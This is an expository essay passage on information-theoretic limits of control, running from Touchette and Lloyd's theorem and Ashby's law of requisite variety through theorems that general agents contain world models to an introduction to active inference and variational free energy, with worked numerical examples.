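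If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up on one time in ten, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the controller has again removed as much entropy as it had information. If the lamp instead starts on with probability 0.2, the same sensor supplies 0.36 bits, but the same rule removes only 0.25. Reports that the lamp is on are wrong 31% of the time, compared with 3% for reports that it is off. Knowing the report therefore still helps predict the lamp's final state, and the missing 0.11 bits are the information the report still carries about that state.

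### A guessing game

*Proof Explained*, the second part of a tutorial on the theorem, applies it to a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five bits, all equally likely, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player's goal is to minimize the entropy of the output.

A player who has seen nothing should enter any string except 00000, for example 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, when the computer picked 00000 and when it picked 11111, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who has seen the first bit can copy it and fill the other places with ones, which matches two of the 32 strings. In general, a player who has seen the first k bits, with k less than five, matches 2^k strings, and the entropy of the output is

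5 − ((2^k + 1)/32) × log₂(2^k + 1)

With all five bits, the player matches every time and the entropy is 0.

| Bits seen | Output entropy | Total reduction | Reduction due to the last bit seen | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.28 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.83 | 6 |

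The limits in the last column use B = 1. A blind player removes only 0.06 bits when all 32 strings are equally likely, but B also covers other starting distributions. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, a player who always entered 11111 would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0. No fixed entry can remove more, because it merges only two strings into one output, which removes at most 1 bit.

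The theorem limits the total but not how much each bit contributes. The first bit the player sees reduces entropy by less than a tenth of a bit, and the fifth reduces it by 2.83 bits.

A harsher version of the game, also from *Proof Explained*, is harder to reconcile with the slogan. Here a wrong entry makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. Suppose the player knows that the computer picked one of two strings but not which. The player's best move is to enter one of them, which gives 00000 half the time and a random one of the other 31 strings half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48. A player with one more bit of information matches the string every time and brings the entropy to 0, which is 3.48 bits better than the best blind play from the same position. The theorem still holds, because B is 0 in this game (if the computer always picks the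 same known string, a blind player can keep the entropy at 0) and the actual reduction, from 1 bit to 0, is no more than 1 bit. So "what the controller could have done without the information" has to refer to the most favourable starting distribution, from which a blind controller may do much better than from the real one.

Information can also be useless or harmful. If the computer ignored the player's entry, seeing all five bits would make no difference. In the original game, a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each one never gets a match. The output keeps its full 5 bits of entropy, so this player does slightly worse than one who has seen nothing.

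Rearranged as I(X;C) ≥ ΔH − B, the theorem gives the minimum information a controller must have to achieve its results. If the entropy in the original game falls from 5 bits to 2.83, the player must have at least 1.17 bits of information, although this player has seen four. A better-chosen test gives a better estimate. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always succeeds, and the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, which requires at least 3 bits of information. In the harsher game, the same test gives the true figure of 4. The inequality proves a modest version of the necessity claim, that a controller must have information about the state to succeed beyond the level its actions alone can provide.

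### The same information, used well or badly

Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures how far a variable is from its target and then subtracts the measured amount. Suppose a room's temperature differs from the target by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the thermometer's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and both are normally distributed. The controller can shift the temperature by any amount. Each reading carries 0.5 bits of information about the temperature.

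A controller that treats the reading as exact cancels the full measured deviation. This replaces the room's original deviation with the thermometer's error, so the spread is still 1 degree and the 0.5 bits of information have not reduced it. A controller that cancels only half of the measured deviation reduces the spread to 0.71 degrees, which lowers the entropy by 0.5 bits, the most the theorem allows. In general, the best fraction to cancel is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the temperature and N is the variance of the thermometer's errors.

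Both controllers have the same information about the state of the room. The second does better because it accounts for how much the room's temperature varies and how reliable the thermometer is. The term I(X;C) does not include this knowledge, although it is much of what people mean by a good model.

### A password worth a million bits

Wentworth conjectured that one bit of observation allows at most one bit of optimisation, but later announced a counterexample developed from readers' suggestions. Wentworth measured optimisation by how much information about a randomly assigned goal an agent could make the outcome carry, which is close to what researchers call empowerment.

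Suppose a channel accepts a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password, and otherwise always outputs 0. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds about once in 2^50 attempts, so it sends on average about a billionth of a bit per attempt. An agent that has seen the password can send the whole million bits, an average gain of 20,000 bits of optimisation for each bit of the password.

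This is compatible with the theorem because Touchette and Lloyd measure how predictable a controller can make the outcome, while Wentworth measures how many outcomes the agent can choose between. The theorem's open-loop term also covers the case in which the blind agent guesses right. The password example shows why the bound claim should not be taken to mean that control grows in step with information. A very small gap in what an agent knows can keep it from using abilities it already has.

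### Ashby's law of requisite variety

More than forty years before Touchette and Lloyd, Ashby proved a similar limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He describes regulation as a game on a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a move the regulator can make, and each cell holds the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always makes the same move gets a different outcome for each disturbance. With nine disturbances and three moves, an outcome can appear at most three times, once in each column. The regulator can therefore produce the same outcome for at most three disturbances, and has to accept at least three different outcomes overall. The general result is the *law of requisite variety*. If variety is measured by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety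 of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's moves. For example, a press photographer whose subjects need twenty different combinations of exposure and distance must have a camera with at least twenty settings.

Ashby also gives a version in terms of entropy. Let D be the disturbance, R the regulator's move and E the outcome, and let K be the most that the environment reduces the entropy when the regulator's move does not vary. Then

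H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − (H(R) − H(R|D))

The expression in brackets is the mutual information between the move and the disturbance, so the inequality becomes H(D) − H(E) ≤ K + I(D;R). This has the same form as Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, with K in place of B. The online entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* attributes K to buffering. For example, the thick walls of an old house keep its temperature fairly steady whatever the heating does.

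The entropy version shows that a regulator needs moves that depend on the disturbance, not just a large choice of them. Ashby concludes that a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a channel of communication allows. In one of the book's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. The general's information comes from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits per letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. Even if the general used every bit perfectly, more than nine million of the enemy's ten million bits of variation would remain uncontrolled. By the same reasoning, a thermostat switch with two positions can never contribute more than 1 bit at each step, however good its thermometer is, because it has only two internal states.

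Dewhurst (1991) objects in *The Status of Requisite Variety* that the law is a limited tautology, and that treating it as an empirical truth can lead designers to miss options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote in his book that the law owes nothing to experiment and is a fact about how one can arrange a table. The warning to designers is also fair, because someone who thinks only about adding sensors and moves may forget to insulate the house, which raises K and reduces the need for both.

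### Systems that need a steady supply of information

Many systems become less predictable if nobody acts. Suppose a robot is balancing a pole, and any error in the pole's position grows by half at each step unless the robot corrects it. A push moves all the possible positions by the same amount, so it doesn't bring them closer together. Every open-loop strategy therefore lets the uncertainty grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, so B is −log₂ 1.5, or about −0.585 bits per step. The robot must receive at least 0.585 bits per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

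If the robot initially knows the pole's position to within 1 centimetre, the uncertainty grows to 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 centimetres after five steps. If it then receives 3 bits, it can tell which of eight equal slices, each 0.95 centimetres wide, the pole is in. At this rate of 0.6 bits per step, the uncertainty ends up slightly smaller than it was at the start. If the robot receives only 2 bits every four steps, or 0.5 per step, the uncertainty grows to 5.1 centimetres and the message reduces it to 1.27. After the next round it is 1.6, and it keeps growing until the pole falls, no matter how cleverly the robot interprets the messages or how hard it can push.

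Control theorists call the general result the *data-rate theorem*. If a linear system has independent parts whose errors grow at each step by factors a₁, a₂ and so on, all greater than 1, the channel from the sensors to the controller must carry more than log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + … bits per step. Parts whose errors shrink on their own add nothing to the required rate.

Touchette and Lloyd tested the corresponding limit on the logistic map, x(t+1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t)), a simple equation that produces chaotic behaviour. With r = 3.7825, x would stay at 0.7356 if it started exactly there, but small differences grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, or 0.59 bits. The controller changed r slightly whenever x came close to 0.7356. According to the theorem, keeping x within an interval of a given width requires a sensor that measures it to within an interval about a third narrower. In simulations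 with about 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to this limit but never beat it. When the sensor had random errors instead of limited resolution, the controller fell well short of the best possible performance because it treated noisy readings as exact, as the first room controller did. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022) extends this approach to turbulent flows, treating the sensor and actuator together as a device that reduces unknown information about the flow.

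### From low entropy to goals

Having mutual information with the present state is a much weaker property than having a world model. The wires in Braitenberg's light-seeking cart carry information about where the lamp is, but they predict nothing. The theorem shows that a successful controller's actions depend on the state, but not that the controller contains anything like a transition function. *Proof Explained* includes among its open problems a theorem about policies that model the dynamics.

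The theorem also covers only a single step. Touchette and Lloyd extend it to continuous time by conditioning on everything the controller has done before, but they leave for future work controllers that remember, learn and adapt. A traveller who crosses a station to read the departure board has not yet made the journey more predictable. The step becomes useful only when the traveller boards the right train. Agents that plan often take such steps, and a limit on what each action achieves immediately reveals little about their purpose.

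Low entropy is also different from success, as the garbage-filled streets showed. Touchette and Lloyd recognized this and called the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control. But some goals don't require even that. A card-shuffling machine, for example, is supposed to make the order of the cards as unpredictable as possible.

Wentworth offers a partial reply, which is to split expected utility into entropy and a second term. Take any utility function u(x), and define a probability distribution M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes. Better outcomes have higher probabilities under M. The most efficient code for outcomes that follow M uses −log₂ M(x) bits for outcome x, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising the expected length of the code. If the outcomes really follow a distribution P, the expected length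 is

H(P) + D(P‖M)

where H(P) is the entropy of the outcomes and D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the number of extra bits that one needs because the code suits M and not P. An agent that maximises utility is thus making the world predictable and making it resemble M, in whatever combination gives the shortest code.

For example, suppose a room can end up at 17, 20 or 23 degrees, with utilities of 0, 2 and 0. Then M gives these temperatures probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

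| Temperature | Entropy | Divergence from M | Expected code length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 17 | 0 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| 17 or 20, equally often | 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Always 20 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2 |

A broken heater that leaves the room at 17 degrees every night gives the room's temperature as little entropy as one that always brings it to 20, so the whole difference between them is in the divergence. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits only the entropy. Repairing the heater so that the room is always at 20 degrees instead of 17 raises utility by 2 without using any information about the state of the room.

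Replacing entropy with utility in the theorem does not work either. The expected gain in utility is an average over combinations of starting state and action, so no policy can do better than the best single combination. A blind controller can achieve that combination if the system starts in the right state. The open-loop term is the maximum over all starting states, so it already equals the largest possible gain, and the bound holds without the mutual information.

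The original theorem is informative for narrow goals, though, because an agent cannot reliably reach one particular outcome without reducing entropy. Suppose the pull-cord lamp starts equally likely to be on or off, and somebody wants it to be off 99% of the time. Its entropy must fall from 1 bit to 0.08, so whatever pulls the cord needs at least 0.92 bits of information about the lamp.

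## Must an agent that can reach many goals know how its world works?

The designer of a controller for the pull-cord lamp can know what pulling the cord does, so the controller doesn't have to. This works because the controller has one goal, which the designer knows in advance. If an agent has to pursue any goal it is given, the designer would have to work out the right actions for every goal beforehand. It seems more likely that such an agent must itself know how its actions change the world.

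*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a rich enough set of goals, an outsider can calculate an approximate transition function for its environment from its policy alone. The result holds for any architecture and training method.

### Goals, depth and failure

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent always sees the full state. It can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, so it can recover from any mistake.

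A simple goal consists of a set of desired states or actions and a time, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine simple goals into sequences, and sequences into either-or goals. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Two sequences satisfy this goal, each with three sub-goals. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

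The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same environment. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible robot could repair a certain machine 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must manage at least 54%. The theorem assumes a deterministic policy but nothing about the agent's beliefs or rationality.

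### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose a robot lives in a house with a sticking door, which opens with probability 0.7 when the robot pushes it. An observer who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the robot an either-or goal:

- flash your lamp, then push the shut door ten times and have it open at most k times, or
- sound your horn, then push the shut door ten times and have it open more than k times.

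The robot has unlimited time to shut the door and return to it between attempts, but it cannot change how often the door opens. It can only pick the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Horn |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Horn |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Lamp |
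| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Lamp |

The observer raises k from 0 until the robot switches from the horn to the lamp. A perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives the correct probability, 7/10. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is within one of the mean. The estimate is therefore off by at most 0.1 with ten attempts and at most 0.001 with a thousand.

An imperfect agent may pick the less likely alternative when the two are close. With δ = 0.1 the robot must still switch at 7, because 0.35 is much less than 90% of 0.65. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer would learn only that the probability is roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

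The observer can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state, and so recover the whole transition function without watching the door or looking inside the robot. Each probability takes at most about n questions, or far fewer if the observer halves the range of k with each question.

### How accurate the model has to be

Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

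|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses the threshold k at which the agent switches. Because the agent's failure rate is at most δ, the number of successes is k or lower with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and k or higher with at least the same probability. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, k is therefore within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. For m attempts, the standard deviation is √(mP(1 − P)), and dividing the distance between k and the mean by m gives the error in the probability. Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the opening signal adds one, so the depth is n = 2m + 1. Substituting this gives the formula.

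| Probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 901 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

An agent that usually fails must still encode an accurate model if it meets the standard for long enough goals. But in the last row the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may ignore an event that happens one time in a hundred. The bound can also overstate the error. In the first row, with 50 attempts, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at exactly 25, which gives no error.

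The formula also gives a version of the bound claim, that the quality of an agent's model limits how much the agent can control. Suppose an agent's choices imply a probability of 0.6 for an event whose true probability is 0.5. Then (n − 1)(1 − δ) can be at most 50, so however well it plans, the agent cannot keep its failure rate to 10% on all goals deeper than 56.

Only a special kind of goal requires this accuracy. An agent that wanders at random in such an environment eventually reaches every state with probability 1. A goal like "reach the kitchen, then reach the charger" has no deadline, so even an agent that knows nothing has a failure rate of zero on it. The theorem depends on choices between alternatives that differ in likelihood, and the alternatives in the proof are bets on something the agent cannot influence. Ordinary tasks do contain choices between more and less likely alternatives.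 In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot can either attempt a difficult repair or look for an engineer, and it needs to know which is more likely to work. But an agent could be good at reaching places and bad at these bets, and the theorem would not apply to it.

### Why the next step alone requires no model

If n = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one, because even perfect performance by an agent that pursues only what happens immediately after its next action puts no limit on any single transition probability.

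Suppose a machine has two buttons, and pressing either one turns on a green light or a red light. The left button turns on the green light with probability 0.9, and the right button does so with probability 0.2. The best policy is to press the left button for green and the right one for red, and it would still be best if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50. The agent has to know which button is more likely to turn on each light, but not the probabilities themselves.

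Their proof uses the extreme case, in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probabilities are, so any policy is consistent with every value between 0 and 1. Goals about repeated attempts provide a scale, because a goal such as "more than seven times out of ten" compares an unknown probability with a known number, while "green next" only compares one unknown probability with another.

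### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. They then questioned the agents using a simpler choice, between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the sticking door, this might be "open ten times in a row" against "stay shut three times in a row". The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

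| Goal depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at about 0.04.

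An agent can fail almost completely at some goals even if its model is nearly accurate, because long runs magnify small errors. Suppose an agent believes that a door opens with probability 0.68 when the true figure is 0.70. Given a choice between 300 openings in a row and 95 failures in a row, it will choose the failures, which are actually about 1,600 times less likely. Its failure rate on that goal is therefore over 99.9%.

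The agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition function from its exploration and planned with the estimate. The extraction algorithm used only their choices, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model that is known to be there. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one. The table also shows that asking about longer goals eventually does little to reduce the error. For agents with 500 steps of training, going from depth 10 to depth 600 reduces it by less than a tenth, presumably because the remaining error is the agents' own.

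Richens and colleagues explain that the same proof applies when an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. The agent's model replaces the true transition function in the proof, so an observer who runs the algorithm learns what the agent in effect believes about the door, with the same error bound.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

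The original theorem doesn't cover agents that randomise or agents that see only part of the state. Cifuentes (2026) extends it to both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that randomises can get by with less knowledge. An ignorant robot choosing between the lamp and the horn can toss a coin and have at least half the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes therefore has to assume that δ is below 1/2, while the original theorem covers deterministic agents with any δ below 1. When δ is below 1/2, a randomising agent must still favour the better alternative if the difference is large, and the observer looks for the threshold at which the more probable first action changes. The guarantee is weaker, with a largest possible error of about 0.12 instead of 0.075 when P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and there are 50 attempts. Cifuentes compares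 this to testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test makes random choices and uses fairly simple facts about arithmetic, while the deterministic AKS algorithm depends on deeper theory.

The extension to partial observability seems stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that can never tell where it is must still encode the transition probabilities of the whole environment. The result still holds because the proof's goals don't require the agent to find its way. A robot that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times, whether or not it notices, and the chance of more than seven openings is the same as for a robot with perfect sight. The robot needs knowledge only to choose its first action, lamp or horn, and it can achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

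This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states rather than observations. If every state produces the same observation, for example, all policies produce the same sequence of observations, so the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities and an observer cannot recover them from it. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases. The result might also fail if there were a time penalty, because wandering at random would no longer be among the best strategies.

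Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The either-or goal is a choice among 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures with ten pushes of the door, and among about 10^15 with 50 pushes. Cifuentes's simpler goals offer a choice between one run of successes and one run of failures, which involves only two sequences. Cifuentes proves that for deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, these goals are enough to recover each probability with an error of order log n / n, which shrinks faster than the original 1/√n. At n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the error is about 0.0009 instead of 0.01. For perfect agents, though, Richens and colleagues' analysis already gave an error of order 1/n.

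Runs are more informative because each extra success or failure multiplies the probability of the run. In the counting version, the chances of "at most k" and "more than k" change slowly near the middle, so an agent with some tolerance for failure can switch between them at several values of k. In the version with runs, a tolerance of 10% usually covers less than one extra repetition. The disadvantage is that both alternatives become almost impossible. A door that opens with probability 0.7 has about a 3 in 10^16 chance of opening 100 times in a row, so nobody could check an agent's competence at this goal by waiting to see whether it succeeds.

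### Adapting to a changed world

So far the environment has stayed the same while the goals varied. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, keep one goal and vary the environment. They ask what an agent must know to choose well after its environment changes, if it knows what has changed but cannot practise first. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To judge each patient's risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease produces symptoms.

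Their answer is a *causal model*, which consists of a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. They consider changes that fix a variable at some value or alter it in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, as well as random mixtures of such changes. If an agent chooses optimally under all of them, its choices determine the causal model of everything that influences its utility, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent gets slightly less utility than the best choice would give, the errors in the probabilities recovered from its choices grow in proportion to that loss, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to make good choices under any such change.

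The proof also works by finding the point at which a choice switches. Suppose a fishing crew gains 1 by going out on a calm day, loses 1 by going out in a storm, and gets 0 by staying in port. Storms come on 10% of days, but on 40% of the days when the barometer reads low. Now suppose the crew knows that somebody has pinned the needle at "low". If they understand that a barometer does not cause the weather, they put the chance of a storm at 10%. If they rely on the correlation, they put it at 40%. They go out in both cases, so we can't tell from this choice alone which estimate they used.

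The observer therefore offers a mixture. With probability q somebody has pinned the needle, and with probability 1 − q a storm is certain. The crew should go out only if the overall chance of a storm is below 0.5. If they understand the causal relationship, that chance is (1 − q) + 0.1q, and they switch at q = 0.56. If they know only the correlation, it is (1 − q) + 0.4q, and they switch at q = 0.83. An observer who knows their utilities can use the switching point to calculate the probability of a storm when the needle is pinned. If that probability is the same when somebody pins the needle at "high", the needle has no influence on storms.

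The crew that relies on the correlation also does worse. At q = 0.7 the true chance of a storm is 0.37, so going out is worth 0.26 on average, but this crew stays in port.

An agent needs to know more to cope with such changes than to reach new goals in the same world. The transition function records that low readings and storms occur together, which is enough to plan for any goal as long as nobody tampers with the barometer. Richens and colleagues make the general argument with two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y within a single time step. The transition function gives the joint probabilities of their values, and almost any such probabilities are compatible with either X causing Y or Y causing X. An agent can therefore pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which variable causes the other, but it needs to know this if somebody else interferes with one of them.

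The transition function still contains some causal knowledge, because it includes the effects of the agent's own actions. If the crew could pin the needle, the function would show that doing so does not make storms more likely. But it can leave out the effects of changes that the agent cannot make itself.

The 2024 theorem has a significant limitation as evidence about control because it covers only decisions that don't affect the relevant parts of the environment. The fishing crew's decisions, for example, don't affect the weather. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, credit Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent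 that copes with fewer to reveal only part of the causal model.

### A table that encodes a model without using it

Suppose the robot with the sticking door runs on a lookup table that lists an action for every goal and every history. Nothing in the robot predicts what the door will do. But the robot gives the same answers to the observer's questions as one that plans, so the observer will extract the same probability of 0.7. Does the robot have a world model?

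The theorem defines an agent by its policy, so it cannot distinguish the two robots. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The conference version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The later title replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what the theorem establishes, as long as "contain" is not taken to mean that the model is a separate component.

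Adlam and colleagues object that such a table would be too large. They are clearly right for the full set of goals, since Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Adlam and colleagues add that a table has no entry for a new goal, so the agent can only interpolate between old ones, which goes wrong when features of the environment interact in unexpected ways.

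But the proof needs only a small part of such a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts there are 51 possible values of k, so about 100,000 entries would cover the first actions for all the bets. These entries encode the transition function. For example, with ten pushes of the door, the robot sounds its horn for k = 0 to 6, and dividing the number of these entries, seven, by ten gives 0.7.

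So the table contains the information, but the robot uses it only to bet. If an engineer changed two of the horn entries to lamp entries, the robot would bet as if the door opened half the time but still take the same routes through the house, because other entries determine those. In a robot that plans with a model, changing the stored probability from 0.7 to 0.5 could change both the bets and the routes. To tell the robots apart, somebody has to alter what is inside them and see how much of their behaviour changes.

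The 2025 theorem doesn't show that a neural network uses the recovered world model, and that model may not identify the direction of cause and effect. Adlam and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the theorem to indicate that a network trained on a structured environment must in effect be using a causal world model.

Even if the objection holds, whatever filled in the table, whether a designer, a training process or evolution, had to get the figure of 0.7 from somewhere. Model-free training can still produce a general agent, but only if it puts enough information about the environment's dynamics into the policy. This result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's theorem. Under that theorem, a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model, but an agent that always sounds its horn would fail many of the bets.

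Yamin and colleagues look somewhat more directly at what the agent stores internally. Their agent is in one of several environments and has to work out which from experience. Suppose a door opens with a push in one house and a pull in another, the doors look identical, and a wrong attempt breaks the handle. By the time it reaches the door, a robot that does well in both houses must have something in its memory that tells the houses apart. Yamin and colleagues calculate how much its memory must differ between the two. If the robot always reaches the door, a wrong move adds 0.9 to its loss after discounting for delay, and its total loss in either house is at most 0.09, then somebody who could read its memory at the door could tell which house it was in at least 90% of the time.

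This still doesn't exclude a lookup table, because the robot could remember everything that has happened and look up the whole history. Remembering the house also isn't the same as modelling it. Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can also recover local transition probabilities from memory, but only if the memory is good enough to predict the value of each action for goals that test what happens next. That assumption is already close to the conclusion. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces worst-case performance with average performance, and proves that if an agent does well on enough clear-cut tests, its memory must preserve the distinctions that matter for prediction. But the tests are bets on what will follow from an action, so an agent that does well at them is already predicting.

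## How does active inference turn prediction into action?

The theorems about general agents start from successful behaviour and work back to what the agent must know. Active inference instead starts by assuming that the agent has a probability model of its own observations, and tries to derive both its beliefs and its actions from that model. Unlike the theorems, it also gives the agent a reason to improve the model.

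Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory in the 2000s to explain how the brain works. Many neuroscientists already thought that brains combine expectations with sensory evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Friston proposed that perception, learning and action all minimise a single quantity, the *variational free energy*, and called this the *free energy principle*. The motivation is that an animal can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so most conceivable observations would mean that something had gone badly wrong. For example, a fish will stay in the water if its observations stay typical of a fish. Friston later extended the principle to anything with a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket, and critics dispute whether all such things have models.

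Neuroscientists still use active inference to model brains. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that visits four places in a maze in a fixed order to get rewards. The agent learned the order separately from the locations, so when the rewards moved, it only had to relearn where they were. Some of its internal states resembled the activity of cells in the frontal cortex of rodents doing the same task, though the comparison was only qualitative.

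### Perception as the reduction of free energy

The agent's *generative model* is a joint probability model of hidden states, observations and actions. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) build it from the probability of each observation in each state, the probability of each next state given the agent's action, beliefs about the starting state, and a prior over plans. The generative model therefore includes a world model and a model of the sensors.

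At a single moment, the model assigns a joint probability p(o,s) to each observation o and state s. To find the exact posterior p(s|o), the agent would have to add up p(o,s) over every possible state. If the state consists of fifty yes-or-no facts about a house, there are more than 10^15 of them. *Variational inference*, a standard technique in statistics, avoids this sum by considering only simple distributions, such as those that treat the fifty facts as independent and so need only fifty numbers. It looks for the one that comes closest to the true posterior. This *approximate posterior*, q(s), then serves as the agent's belief state. The search minimises

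F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

where E_q is the average over states, weighted by q. The logarithms are natural, so F is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Because p(o,s) = p(s|o) p(o), the formula is equivalent to

F = −ln p(o) + D(q(s) ‖ p(s|o))

The first term is the *surprise* of the observation, a technical measure of how improbable it was under the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate and true posteriors. It is never negative, so the free energy is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal when q is the exact posterior.

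For example, the heating controller from earlier raised its estimate that the hallway door was open from 0.30 to 0.77 when the temperature rose slowly. Its model gave a slow rise a probability of 0.31, a surprise of 1.17 nats. The table shows the free energy of four possible beliefs, split into *complexity*, the divergence of the belief from the prior, and *inaccuracy*, how badly the belief accounts for the reading.

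| Belief that the door is open | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 1.29 |

The minimum is at 0.77, the same answer that Bayes' rule gave. Using Bayes' rule directly is quicker for a single door, but the free energy method still gives an approximate answer when the exact calculation is too difficult.

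### Preferences as predictions

Better beliefs can reduce free energy only to the level of the surprise. To reduce the surprise itself, the agent has to act so that it gets different observations. Suppose a controller's model gives a high probability to a reading of 20 degrees, and the thermometer reads 17. If the prediction stays fixed, the controller can reduce the surprise only by turning on the heater. In early versions of active inference, agents acted this way to reduce their present free energy, and the prediction served as a setpoint.

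Active inference represents a preference as a prior probability. In Parr and Friston's *Generalised free energy and active inference* (2019), the reward for an observation is the logarithm of its prior probability. Wentworth's conversion of utilities into probabilities, with e in place of 2, turns any reward function r(o) into such a prior, P̃(o). If food is worth +3, a shock −3 and neither 0, their prior probabilities are 0.950, 0.002 and 0.047. The agent can have a separate, unbiased prediction Q of what each plan would lead to, so it doesn't have to believe that it will find food 95% of the time.

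To look further ahead, the agent scores each plan by its *expected free energy*, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015. For a plan π and a single future step, it is

G(π) = E_Q[ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

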